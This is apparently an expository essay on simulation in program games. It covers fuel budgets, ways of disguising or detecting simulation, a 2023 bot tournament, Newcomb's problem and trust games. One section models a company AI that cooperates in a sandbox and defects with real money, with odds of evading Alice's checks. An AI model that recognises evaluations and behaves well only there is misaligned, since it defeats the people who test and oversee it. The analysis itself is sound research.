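Security researchers later hoped to remove the remaining differences, partly so that malicious software couldn't tell when it was being studied. In *Compatibility is Not Transparency*, Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues conclude that this is fundamentally infeasible, and impractical as well. A virtual machine can slow down its clock to hide its overhead. But a program can also compare how long two operations take, or use messages from outside as a second clock, and the false time has to agree with all of these.

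To make everything agree, a simulator would eventually have to simulate the whole computer cycle by cycle. Garfinkel and colleagues say such a simulation can run about 25,000 times slower than the real machine. At that speed, a simulator with 10 seconds could simulate 0.4 milliseconds of its opponent's running time. The slowdown also puts the simulation further behind any clock it doesn't control.

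Much of this argument doesn't apply to a program game in a closed interpreter. The programs have no network or second processor, so a program's only independent measure of time is the number of steps it has taken. The argument also leaves out simulators that edit a program to disable its tests, because such a simulator would need to know the tests in advance. In a program game, the simulator has its opponent's source code and might find the tests there. Readings are therefore easier to forge than on a real computer, but the shortage of fuel is just as hard to hide.

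### A successful disguise in 2023

In 2023, a simulator won an iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament by hiding a clue unrelated to fuel. The entries were JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, and each match lasted 1 to 100 rounds. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, a prediction market on the winner, gives the rules and results.

Each bot received its opponent's source code and a function called *f* that could run it. Before running the code, *f* stored it in a variable called *a*, which didn't exist in a real game, so a bot could detect that it was being simulated by looking for *a*. It could also tell from the name of the function that was running.

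One entry used these signs to attack simulators. If it detected that it was a copy, it issued a command that would shut down the whole tournament program, which would disqualify the simulating bot from the entire tournament. The organiser's list of disqualified bots includes one removed "for daring to simulate bot 42", and bot 42 was probably this entry.

The winner, by an entrant called Multicore, contained a compressed version of the organiser's code for creating bots. It simulated opponents by building copies with this code instead of using *f*, and the copies had the expected function name and no variable *a*.

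The bot used its simulations to predict the opponent's moves in the current round and, if the bot defected twice in a row, in the next two rounds. If the predictions were "cooperate", "defect" and "defect", the opponent was willing to cooperate but punished defection, so the bot played tit for tat. Otherwise, it defected. The bot scored 85 points and the runner-up scored 80. Each of the 42 valid entries would have scored 84 if they had all cooperated.

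Nobody tested how much of this score came from the disguise. The strategy may have mattered more. In their own analysis, Multicore found that much of the difference between the leading bots came from entries designed to cooperate only with particular opponents. But the disguise protected the bot from disqualification, which would have voided its score.

The disguise was also incomplete. To avoid an endless regress, the winner simulated its opponents against tit for tat instead of against itself. Its code shows that it gave each simulated opponent its own real ID number but the text of tit for tat. An opponent that knew the winner's code could have detected the mismatch, but the winner was a private entry, so rival programmers hadn't seen its code.

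In this tournament, fuel was a poor clue to whether a game was real. A bot that took more than a second was disqualified from the whole event, so using most of that second to check would have been reckless.

The organiser redesigned the system for a sequel. According to Manifold, bots now ran in separate processes, and a new function let them simulate each other under a time limit that the simulating bot chose. Running bots separately prevented them from shutting down the tournament, but it was slow. Multicore completed only 200 of about 1,200 test matches in an hour, and estimated that the new code took at least a hundred times as long as the old code. An entrant found that simulations of simple bots regularly timed out with a limit of 200 milliseconds. A real player had a full second, so simulated and real players again had different time budgets.

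### Keeping the budget secret

Another approach is to keep authors from knowing what budget real players will get. A program that reads a budget of 9,900 can tell it is a copy only if its author knew that real players get 10,000.

The reader who planned the 2011 contest with payoffs of 7, 4, 2 and 0 tried this. His contest ran in MATLAB, a programming environment for numerical work. Strategies couldn't read each other's code but could run it, and on each of a match's 100 turns they were told their time limit. He announced only that the limit would be between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds. He called the solution "far from ideal" and asked for a better one.

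He didn't want to hide the time from the strategies, since that would make it very hard for them to avoid running out, which gave both players zero for the turn. One of his example players, Everyman, simulated its opponent against a series of basic strategies, checked the time after each, and chose the best one so far if time was getting short. A strategy running a copy of Everyman could also shorten the simulation by giving the copy less time.

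MATLAB's uneven speed made planning harder. One simulated turn of tit for tat against itself took about 0.00015 seconds, so even the shortest time budget allowed around 60 turns. But about one time in a hundred, everything took three to five times as long for reasons the organiser couldn't identify, so he advised entrants to leave a margin.

Hiding the simulation also depended on a rule that a strategy could keep nothing from one turn to the next except a record of past moves. If it had been able to store its budget readings, it could have learned the real budget within a few turns and treated any lower figure as a sign of simulation.

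### Budgets spread evenly over a range

Even a program without memory can get some evidence from a secret budget about whether it is being simulated. Suppose a real player's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, every simulator gives half of its budget to the copy it runs, and all readings are accurate. The copies then have between 0.005 and 0.05 seconds. The table shows what happens to 90 real players and 90 copies.

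| Reading in seconds | Real players | Copies | What a program can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 0 | 10 | It is a copy |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 40 | 80 | It is twice as likely to be a copy |
| Above 0.05 | 50 | 0 | It is a real player |

A program that starts with even odds can therefore be certain in 60 cases out of 180. In most of these cases, it is a real player. More than half of all real players read a budget that no copy could have, so they learn that they are real with almost no computation. A program that can't read its budget can reach the same conclusion if it is still running after 0.05 seconds, but by then it has used at least half its time.

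A simulator hides the difference better if it passes on more of its budget to the copy. If simulators keep only a tenth, copies have between 0.009 and 0.09 seconds, and only one real player in nine has a reading that no copy could have. For readings that both could have, the odds in favour of being a copy fall to 10 to 9.

But if every player simulates, no choice of budgets can hide the difference completely. Each copy gets less fuel than its simulator had, so copies have less fuel on average than real players, provided the average is finite. The two groups therefore can't have the same distribution of budgets, and some fuel readings must be more common in one group than in the other.

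Simulators might hide the difference if only players with large budgets simulate, because their copies could then have as much fuel on average as a typical real player.

### Budgets that hide the difference completely

The following example is an illustration, not a published result, and none of the contests used its rule. It relies on the exponential distribution, which describes how long something lasts if the chance of it ending in the next moment is the same however long it has already lasted.

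Suppose budgets have an exponential distribution with mean *μ*. The chance that a budget *B* is more than *x* is e^(−*x*/*μ*). A player simulates only if its budget is more than a fixed reserve, *θ*. It keeps *θ* for itself and gives the remaining *B* − *θ* to the copy. Among players who simulate, the chance that the copy gets more than *x* is

e^(−(*θ* + *x*)/*μ*) / e^(−*θ*/*μ*) = e^(−*x*/*μ*).

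This is the same as the chance that a real player has more than *x*. The copies' budgets therefore have the same distribution as real players' budgets, even though each copy has less fuel than its simulator. This is possible because the players with small budgets, who would have passed on the least, don't simulate.

With a mean of 10,000 units and a reserve of 1,000, a player has enough fuel to simulate with probability e^(−0.1), so about 90% of players simulate. If a copy follows the same rule, it also has about a 90% chance of simulating, and so does the copy inside it. For example, a player that draws 12,400 units starts a chain of 12 copies, the last of which has 400 units and has to move without simulating.

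On average, there are about 9.5 copies for each real player. Given only this average, a program has about a 9.5% chance of being real. Reading its budget doesn't change that chance, whether the reading is 300 or 30,000.

A player also can't tell whether the game is real by burning fuel to see if it runs out. Burning 5,000 units leaves about 61% of real players and the same share of copies still running, so the survivors have less fuel and the same odds of being in a real game as before. Surviving could make a real game more likely if every real player had exactly 10,000 units and copies had less.

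*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* uses the same idea to hide how deeply a program is nested. Its programs receive a shared sequence of random numbers and count the entries before the first one below a small threshold, ε. If the count is zero, a program moves immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players, itself included, and gives them the sequence with some entries removed from the start. The remaining entries look like a fresh random sequence, so a simulated program can't tell that any are missing.

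However, the random sequence is an input, which a simulator can change freely. The model has no fuel limit and treats comparing each number with ε as instantaneous. It solves the problem of hiding depth but not that of hiding a shortage of steps.

### What the exponential rule needs

The organiser has to draw a new budget for each player at random. With a mean of 10,000 units, about one player in ten gets less than 1,000, and one in a hundred gets less than about 100, so some players will lose through bad luck alone. One in a hundred gets more than 46,000.

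An organiser would probably want to cap the largest budgets, but a cap would let a few players tell that the game is real. With a cap of 100,000 units and a reserve of 1,000, no copy can have more than 99,000, so a player with more than that must be in the real game. Only about one real player in 20,000 would have that much.

Each player also has to pass everything above its reserve to a single copy. If it split the fuel evenly between two copies, each would have 5,000 units on average. At even prior odds, a player that read 1,000 units would then be 1.8 times as likely to be a copy as to be real, and one that read 20,000 would be 3.7 times as likely to be real as to be a copy. A simulator that always passed on exactly 500 units would hide the difference even less well, because a real player would hardly ever have exactly that many.

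The figure of 90% at every level assumes that both players keep the same reserve, but the disguise works even if their reserves differ. If one player keeps 1,000 units and the other keeps 3,000, the second simulates only 74% of the time, but the copies of both still have exponential budgets with a mean of 10,000. The reserve can't depend on the player's own budget, as it would if each player kept 10% of its budget.

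A player must be able to read its budget to follow the rule, unless the machine provides a command that passes on everything except a fixed reserve. The budget must also be the only clue to whether the player is a simulated copy. A clock that shows when the match began would still reveal a copy, as would a deeper stack or a variable like the one in the 2023 tournament. The simulator can't fake those readings with a slow interpreter, because using ten units of fuel per step would cut the copy's mean budget from 10,000 steps to 1,000.

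A simulation can predict the wrong move even if the program inside can't distinguish it from a real game. Suppose a program defects if it has more than 10,000 units and cooperates otherwise, and that it defects in about 37% of both real games and simulations. If the copy's budget is drawn independently of the real opponent's, the two make the same move only 53% of the time. The original mimic, with its fixed 9,900 units, could never get a wrong answer in a language that is monotone in fuel. Random budgets remove that guarantee if programs can read them.

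### Letting the organiser pay

A copy runs short of fuel because it uses the simulator's fuel. If the organiser ran the simulations and gave every copy the full 10,000 units, neither reading nor probing would reveal whether a program was being simulated.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device of this kind for AI agents, meaning anything from a short script to a large language model. Before the agents move, the device shows them a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated agents also see a simulation before they move, and so on. To make the chain end, the device has a small chance, such as 1%, of refusing each request to simulate.

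The device needs recursion to hide whether an agent is real. If it ran only one simulation, the agents inside would see no simulation before they moved, so any agent that saw one would know that it was itself real. With recursion, an agent might watch 40 nested simulations and still not know whether another pair of agents is watching it. The chance that it is real is 1%, whatever number of simulations it sees.

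Kovarik and colleagues assume that agents can't distinguish a good enough simulation from reality, and acknowledge that this can be a problem. Giving simulated and real agents equal fuel would remove one reason to doubt the assumption, but would require much more computation. With a 1% chance of refusal, the device runs 99 simulations on average, each with two agents. If every agent used 10,000 units of fuel, a match would need about 2 million units for the simulations and 20,000 for the real game.

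The organiser would also need to limit the number of simulations, since a chain can be much longer than average. If the limit were 500, agents who had watched 500 simulations would know they were real. This would happen in about one match in 150.

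## What an agent gains by knowing it is simulated

Against a mimic, a program that cooperates only when it is being simulated scores 7 points, 3 more than a program that always cooperates. But real detectors make mistakes, and some mistakes lose more points than others.

### The payoff of an imperfect detector

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It uses the same payoffs as before and assumes that the opponent is a mimic that runs the agent once, always gets a move back and copies it. It also assumes that only the real game counts towards the agent's score, and that the agent's errors when simulated are independent of its errors in the real game.

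Suppose an agent cooperates when it thinks it is simulated and defects otherwise. It always recognises the top level, but it misses a simulation with probability *β*. It gets 7 if it recognises the simulation. If it misses, the mimic copies its defection and both get 2. The agent's average payoff is

7(1 − *β*) + 2*β* = 7 − 5*β*.

This is more than 4 whenever *β* is below 0.6, so a detector can miss more than half of all simulations and still be worth using. (An agent that can randomise gets a little value from even weaker detectors. At *β* = 0.7, defecting every time the game seems real earns 3.5, but defecting on one such occasion in seven earns about 4.01.)

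A copy that fails a probe in the 2011 interpreter returns nothing, so the probe fits this formula only if the mimic treats a missing answer as cooperation. If copies' budgets are spread evenly, as in the earlier table of probes, the agent gets 4.5 on average with a 5,000-unit probe and 6.5 with a 9,000-unit probe, while any probe shorter than 4,000 units does worse than steady cooperation. If the mimic treats a missing answer as defection, it defects whether or not the copy passes the probe, and the agent gets 2 however much fuel it uses.

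Now suppose the agent's signal carries no information. The agent then defects with the same probability *p* in both places.

| Copy's move | Real agent's move | Probability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | (1 − *p*)² | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | *p*(1 − *p*) | 7 |
| Defect | Cooperate | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | *p*² | 2 |

The average is 4 − *p* − *p*², which is highest when *p* is zero. An agent that can't tell whether it is a copy should therefore always cooperate with a mimic. When budgets are exponentially distributed, no player can tell whether it is a copy.

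Agents can also mistake the real game for a simulation. If this happens with probability *α*, the average becomes 7 − 5*β* − 3*α* + *αβ*. A false alarm usually loses the agent 3 points, because it cooperates when it could have exploited the mimic, whereas a miss usually loses it 5. An agent can do well by defecting only when it is certain that the game is real. In the earlier example with secret budgets, five real players in nine read a budget that no copy could have, so an agent that defects only on those readings averages about 5.67.

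The calculation leaves out how the mimic's author would respond to detectors. A mimic gets 0 when the detector works and 2 when it fails, so an author who expects detectors would do better to submit a program that defects outright, and even a perfect detector gets only 2 from a defector. Suppose a share *r* of opponents are mimics, and the rest cooperate with steady cooperators but defect against any program whose code contains a detector. A perfect detector then averages 2 + 5*r*, which beats the steady cooperator's 4 only if *r* is above 0.4.

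### "I may be the simulation"

The case for cooperating when in doubt also has a philosophical version, which grew out of Newcomb's problem, first discussed in print by Robert Nozick in 1969. In the problem, a Predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the Predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

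People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. But the Predictor filled the boxes before you chose, so taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever they contain. Evidential decision theory recommends one box because it treats your choice as evidence about the contents. Causal decision theory normally recommends both because it counts only what your choice causes.

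In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued for taking one box in Newcomb's problem without giving up ordinary causation. You could base your choice on anything, such as whether some phrase from a childhood memory has an odd number of letters. A Predictor that is reliable even then must be able to predict everything else about you. Aaronson concluded that it must be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you.

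When you face the boxes, you therefore can't know whether you are the original or the copy. If you are the copy, your choice affects the money, because the Predictor fills the box according to what you do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson calls this the only justification for taking one box that makes sense to him.

The first commenters on the blog post doubted that prediction requires a full copy. One suggested that the Predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain, and later added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the Predictor could check whether you had heard of it and accepted it. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson concedes that limited data is often enough to make useful predictions. He had written a simple program that guessed which of two keys people would press next and was right about 70% of the time.

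The argument also works only if the simulated copy cares about the original's money, which Aaronson told another reader he was assuming. Whether a person's copy would care is debatable, but a programmer can build this in, because the simulated and real runs follow the same code and only the real game earns points.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) quantify the argument in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* If an agent assigns equal probability to being the original and the copy, taking one box causes an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500, over taking both. With these payoffs, taking one box is better whenever the probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

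Against a mimic, the possible gain and loss from cooperating are much closer in size. Suppose an agent expects its other run to cooperate. If it is the copy, cooperating raises the real agent's payoff from 0 to 4. If it is the real agent, cooperating lowers its payoff by 3. It should therefore cooperate if its chance of being the copy is above 3/7, or about 43%. One copy for each real agent suggests a chance of 50%, just above this threshold.

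People disagree about how to count copies. Cooper and colleagues imagine a Predictor that is right 75% of the time because it simulates you if a coin lands tails and otherwise fills the box at random. On one view, your chance of being the copy is 1/4, because you would face the boxes however the coin landed, so tails keeps its probability of 1/2, and given tails you are equally likely to be the copy or the original. Another view puts the chance at 1/3 by treating the two of you under tails and the one under heads as equally likely. Both views favour taking one box here. An earlier result by Piccione and Rubinstein supports the second view when the dependence comes from exact copies. Causal reasoning with those probabilities is then compatible with the policy you would have chosen in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to many other kinds of dependence but show that it can fail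 if a small change in your policy makes the other party's behaviour change abruptly.

### The causal decision theorist's reply

Radford Neal defends causal decision theory in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), but he agrees with Aaronson about simulations. If the Predictor simulates your thoughts and you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the original, causal decision theory recommends taking one box. Cooper and colleagues list a 2006 work by Neal among the early sources of this argument, which makes his agreement less of a concession.

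Neal objects to applying the conclusion when nobody is running a copy. A Predictor could sort people by age, education and other traits, and predict that you will do whatever most people in your category do. It would only need to be right slightly more than 50.05% of the time for evidential decision theory to recommend taking one box. But your choice wouldn't change your category or the contents of the box, so Neal says you should take both boxes.

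Neal compares this to a standard example in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by quitting. Defenders of one-boxing could answer that the lesion isn't a prediction of anyone's choice. Cooper and colleagues also mention a broader view, that you should identify with anything certain to act exactly as you do, even if it isn't a literal simulation.

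Program games contain both kinds of predictor. A mimic runs its opponent, so it meets Neal's condition for taking one box if the copy can't tell that it is a copy. A program that judges opponents by their running time or the number of parentheses in their code is closer to a Predictor that uses categories. Even then, a programmer is in a better position than someone standing in front of the boxes, because the programmer chooses the program's text before the opponent examines it, and that choice causes both the prediction and the move. The philosophical dispute matters more for an agent that decides afresh what to do in each run.

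### Paying to simulate

A mimic always simulates the other player and copies its move. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, instead study a player who can give up some of her payoff to simulate the other, and who then makes whatever move is best for her. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would defect whatever she learned, so simulation would achieve nothing. Simulation is more useful when one player has to decide whether to trust the other.

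In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, it makes $50,000, which Alice and the company split. If it defects, the company takes everything. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

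Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect and walks out. Suppose she can instead pay 7 to run the AI in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what it will do. Always simulating isn't stable, because the AI would then always cooperate, so Alice would save the 7 and trust it without simulating, and the company would then tell it to defect.

The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. The company makes the AI defect 7% of the time, so the expected loss that simulation prevents, 7% of 100, equals the price of simulating. Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. A defecting AI therefore earns the company 150 one time in six, or 25 on average, the same as a cooperating one. Alice averages 16.25 and the company 25, whereas without simulation both would get nothing. The equilibrium in which Alice walks out still exists, so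 simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

According to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Alice simulates the AI five times in six at any price between 0 and 20, but the AI's rate of defection falls in proportion to the price. Above 20, Alice walks out because simulation isn't worth buying. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that, apart from some games with ties, sufficiently cheap simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation.

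Other games give different results. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. But it can also hurt the simulator, as in this game, where the row player simulates:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player plays Left, which is better for them whatever the row player does, and the row player answers Down and gets 2. If the row player is sure to simulate them, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and answer Up. The row player then gets only 1.

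Simulation can hurt both the simulator and the agent being simulated. Suppose two people could start a business, and one of them would protect their share of the profit with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first won't agree to start the business, and both miss out on the profit.

### When the simulator learns only the odds

These results assume that a simulation reveals the exact move, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) considers a simulator who learns only the probability of each move. In its trust game, Alice lends money to Bob, whose robot decides whether to repay her. She gains 20 if it repays her and loses 100 if it doesn't, and simulating the robot costs 2.

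Here simulation doesn't help. If Alice would trust a robot that always cooperates, she would also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Bob earns more from the second. He can keep lowering the rate to about 83.5%, where Alice gains almost nothing by trusting the robot instead of walking out, and less than the 2 she paid to simulate. She therefore has no reason to simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks out. The paper proves that this kind of simulation doesn't make both players better off whenever the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding, provided that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both.

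Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially and the robot can't tell how much she trusts it. Partial trust brings her a gain of 10 or a loss of 25. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches from full to partial trust, which costs Bob money. He therefore mostly stays at that rate, which leaves Alice enough profit to pay for simulating. Simulation can also help when players have to trust each other and choose between several joint projects.

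Learning only the odds has an advantage in the password example because a robot can generate its password at random, so a simulation reveals nothing worth stealing. Neither kind of simulation is better in every game. Deciding whether the weaker kind helps in a given game is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large games.

### What detection would change

All of these theorems assume that the simulated agent can't use knowledge of the simulation. The 2023 paper explicitly assumes that the AI either doesn't learn that it is in a simulation or can't react to it. The 2025 paper builds the assumption into its definitions, under which the simulator sees the same strategy that the robot plays. Kovařík and colleagues list the assumption among the limitations of their 2023 work and warn that it may be hard to satisfy as AI agents become more capable.

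The 2023 example can be extended to show how much depends on whether an agent knows it is simulated. The figures in the next two paragraphs are illustrative and come from neither paper. Suppose the company can tell its AI to cooperate in a sandbox and defect when the money is real. The AI never mistakes the real job for a sandbox, but it has probability *β* of failing to recognise a sandbox. Alice can run one simulation.

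Even if Alice simulates every time, this AI escapes detection with probability 1 − *β* and earns the company 150(1 − *β*) on average. Honest cooperation earns 25, so the dishonest plan is better if *β* is below 5/6. Alice then can't deter it and has to walk out. If the AI recognises even one sandbox in five, the cooperative equilibrium disappears. Cooperation survives if it recognises only one in ten, but Alice then simulates about 93% of the time, the AI is dishonest about 8% of the time, and Alice averages 15.3 instead of 16.25.

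The company loses the most when its AI can recognise a sandbox. Its payoff falls from 25 to 0, so it would want to prove to Alice that the AI can't do this. Repeating the simulation would help Alice only if the AI's mistakes varied from run to run, and each extra run would lower her payoff by another 7.

In the password example, detecting the simulation would help both players. The simulated player could choose a decoy password in simulations and a different one in the real game. The simulator would have no reason to try the decoy, and the two could start the business after all.

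### A move that announces the simulation

In the 2011 discussion of Yudkowsky's variants, a reader argued that a clever program might always be able to detect a simulation, and that it might then do best to say so. The reader proposed a third move, S, which would give the player who chose it 0 and give the opponent whatever it would have got against a cooperator.

In the real game, S is always worse than defecting, which earns 7 or 2. In a simulation, playing S carries no penalty because the copy's moves aren't scored. The reader therefore thought a player could use S to tell the simulator, in effect, "I'm smarter than you and I know you're simulating me". A player who had ever used S in a scored round would be exposed as a bluffer.

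The announcement is credible only if the program can tell that it is being simulated. In a language that is monotone in fuel, a program that returns S when simulated also returns S in the real game, given the same input. It gets 0, and a simulator that predicts this can defect and get 7. A program that can read its fuel meter could return S when simulated and something else in the real game. If such a program returns S, the simulator has good evidence that the program detected the simulation, since few people would write a program to get 0.

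But this evidence gives the simulator no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, because it does better by defecting whether the real program cooperates, defects or plays S. A program that can detect a mimic's simulation also has no reason to announce it, because returning "cooperate" would get it a payoff of 7.

The reader had matches of many rounds in mind and thought S would be the best way to get an opponent to cooperate on the last turn. That is unlikely to work, because nobody can punish a defection after the last turn. S could be more useful earlier in a match. A simulator that sees S learns that its forecasts are worthless and can switch to tit for tat, which needs no simulation. Against tit for tat, a program that defects from some round on gains 3 points in the first of those rounds and loses 2 in each later one. If at least two rounds would be left after the first defection, the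 program does better to keep cooperating for now.

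## Strategies that work without knowing

Tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move, but a one-shot game has no previous moves. A program can instead simulate its opponent and copy the simulated move, but if both programs do this, they start an endless chain of simulations. A random draw can end the chain without the program that makes it needing to determine whether it is being simulated.

### Cooperating once in a while

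In 2011, a LessWrong reader suggested a bot that has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the other bot's code. When two such bots meet, one of the nested copies eventually draws the 1% and cooperates. The program running that copy then cooperates too, and so does each program above it, up to the real player. The reader wanted the chance to be as small as possible, but noted that lowering it increases the average running time.

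In the discussion before the 2013 tournament, an entrant posted pseudocode for the same idea under the name MimicBot, with a small number ε in place of the 1%. Oesterheld analysed this program, which he calls the ε-grounded FairBot, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) and compared it to tit for tat. Both start by cooperating and then copy the opponent's last move, which for this program means the opponent's move one level further down in the simulation.

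Another design from 2013 gave each bot a rank. A bot of rank 2 ran its opponent against a bot of rank 1, which ran the opponent against a bot of rank 0, which simply cooperated. This always stops, but the simulated copy of the opponent faces a lower-ranked bot than the real opponent does, and it can detect the difference by reading that bot's text. FairBot passes on its own text unchanged, so the copy and the real opponent get the same input.

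The tournament was a poor test of either design. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and moved at random.

### Why defecting against it doesn't pay

Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability *q* against FairBot, both when simulated and in the real game. FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. With payoffs of 7, 4, 2 and 0, an opponent that always defects gets 7 with probability ε and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 5ε on average. An opponent that always cooperates gets 4, so always defecting is worse whenever ε is below 0.4.

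An opponent that randomises makes the limit stricter. Its average payoff is

2 + 5ε + (3 − 6ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If ε is at most 0.25, the opponent does best by always cooperating (*q* = 1). If ε is 0.3, an opponent that cooperates 86% of the time gets about 4.01 on average, slightly more than it would by always cooperating. MimicBot's author gave a limit of 0.5 for ε, but that tournament had different payoffs.

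When ε is at most 0.25, two FairBots therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which each gets 4. But FairBot loses a little against an unconditional defector, averaging 1.8 instead of 2 at ε = 0.1, much as tit for tat loses the first round to a defector.

The argument holds only if *q* is the same in the simulation and in the real game. An opponent that can check its remaining fuel can cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game, which earns it 7 whatever ε is. FairBot doesn't need to detect whether it is a copy, but it is safe only against opponents that can't detect whether they are copies.

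### Fifty levels of fuel

Suppose each player has 10,000 units of fuel, and each program in the chain uses 200 to make its draw, start a simulation and read the result. The fuel covers 50 programs, including the real player. The chain runs out of fuel if none of them draws the ε, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^50.

| ε | Average number of simulations with no limit | Chance of an overrun | Levels needed to keep overruns below 1% | Payoff of a steady defector |
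|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 61% | 459 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 7.7% | 90 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.5% | 44 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.001% | 21 | 3 |

The 2011 advice to make the chance as small as possible is bad when fuel is limited, because most chains overrun at 1%. At 10%, very few do, and a defector still does much worse than a cooperator.

The harm from an overrun depends on the default move. In the 2011 interpreter, where programs pass on fixed allowances, an overrun stops the whole chain and the real player receives "exhausted". Suppose it then defects. The two players make separate draws, so one chain may overrun while the other finishes. At ε = 0.01, this happens in almost half of all matches, and one player gets 7 while the other gets 0. Both players overrun in another 37%. The average payoff is 3.03, compared with 3.99 at ε = 0.1. A cooperative default would lead both players to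 cooperate in all of these matches, but it would also let any stalling program exploit FairBot.

The 40th program in such a chain has only about 2,200 units of fuel left. In a language that is monotone in fuel, the program can't act on this.

If programs can read the fuel meter, the 40th program can tell immediately that it is a copy. FairBot could then be written to cooperate outright when it has too little fuel for another simulation, so chains of simulations between two FairBots would never run out of fuel. The real FairBot would still run its opponent with nearly full fuel, so a program that always defects would gain nothing from the change. But the meter would also let other programs cooperate only when they are copies, unless the budgets follow something like the exponential rule.

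The host of AXRP argued to Oesterheld that long chains are also wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. When two FairBots meet, every level except the deepest only passes "cooperate" upwards. Oesterheld suggested that a program could first analyse its opponent's code and, if it recognised another FairBot, sample the depth of the chain directly and skip the nested runs. The program would save most of the fuel this way, but only against opponents it recognises.

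### Three players and a shared random sequence

In a three-player game, FairBot would have to simulate both opponents, and each simulated program would simulate two more unless it skipped simulation, which it does with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, each program starts 1.8 others on average, and the tree of simulations has only a one in nine chance of ever stopping, however much fuel the players have.

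Running one opponent at random keeps the tree small, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a game where this isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish either of them. If player 1 runs player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been responding to a defection by player 3.

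The paper's solution is the shared sequence of random numbers described earlier, from which every program reads the same depth, *T*. No branch of the tree can go deeper than *T* levels. A program at depth *T* runs all the players at every smaller depth, which gives it a history of *T* rounds. It can then follow a rule such as "cooperate until somebody defects, then punish whoever defected first".

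Results about which payoffs players can sustain in this way are called folk theorems. Here, the players can sustain any combination of payoffs they could reach by coordinating their moves, if each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. The proof covers only programs that halt against each other with probability 1, so it doesn't apply to an opponent that loops forever.

The simulations can use a lot of fuel. In a game with *n* players, a program at depth *T* starts (*n* + 1)^*T* − 1 runs, counting the runs inside other runs. With three players and a depth of 10, this is more than a million runs, but only 30 of them are distinct. If the machine stores and reuses each result, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially as ε shrinks.

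The model has no fuel limit, so it needs no rule for how much fuel to deduct from each program that requests a stored result. If every program loses the full amount, storing the result saves no fuel. If only the first one does, a program that can measure the fuel used by a call might detect that another program has already made the same call, which could be a new clue that it is a copy.

### What private randomness can't do

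Without a shared sequence, each program draws its own depth. This is enough to deter defection in the game where player 1 can punish either of the others. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but loses 3 if player 1 punishes it and another 3 if player 3 defects in response. Players 1 and 3 each notice the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so defecting doesn't pay if ε is below 1/6.

It isn't enough when punishing a defector takes two players. In another of the paper's examples, three pirates split 30 gold pieces equally if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single pirate can't afford a lawyer after a defection. Defecting in response doesn't hurt pirate 1, who is first in line for the gold.

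Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever her depth is at least *t*, where *t* is the largest number her depth reaches in at least three quarters of games. Another pirate can see that she defects only if his own depth is greater than *t*. Defecting gains her 4 unless the other two both hire the lawyer, in which case she loses 1. To deter her, they must both hire the lawyer at least three quarters of the time, so pirate 2's depth must be greater than *t* at least that often.

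But then pirate 2 could defect whenever his depth is greater than *t*. To deter him, pirate 1's depth would have to be greater than *t* + 1 at least three quarters of the time, which is impossible because *t* was the largest such number.

The paper proves that no set of programs that rely on simulation can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. The proof excludes programs that loop forever in response to an unwanted move. Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can sustain full cooperation, although they remain fragile. More fuel wouldn't help the simulators, because the proof already allows them unlimited time.

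### Watching a simulation of the same game

Kovarik and colleagues prove that their device, which shows the agents nested simulations of their own game before they move, is strategically equivalent to a repeated game.

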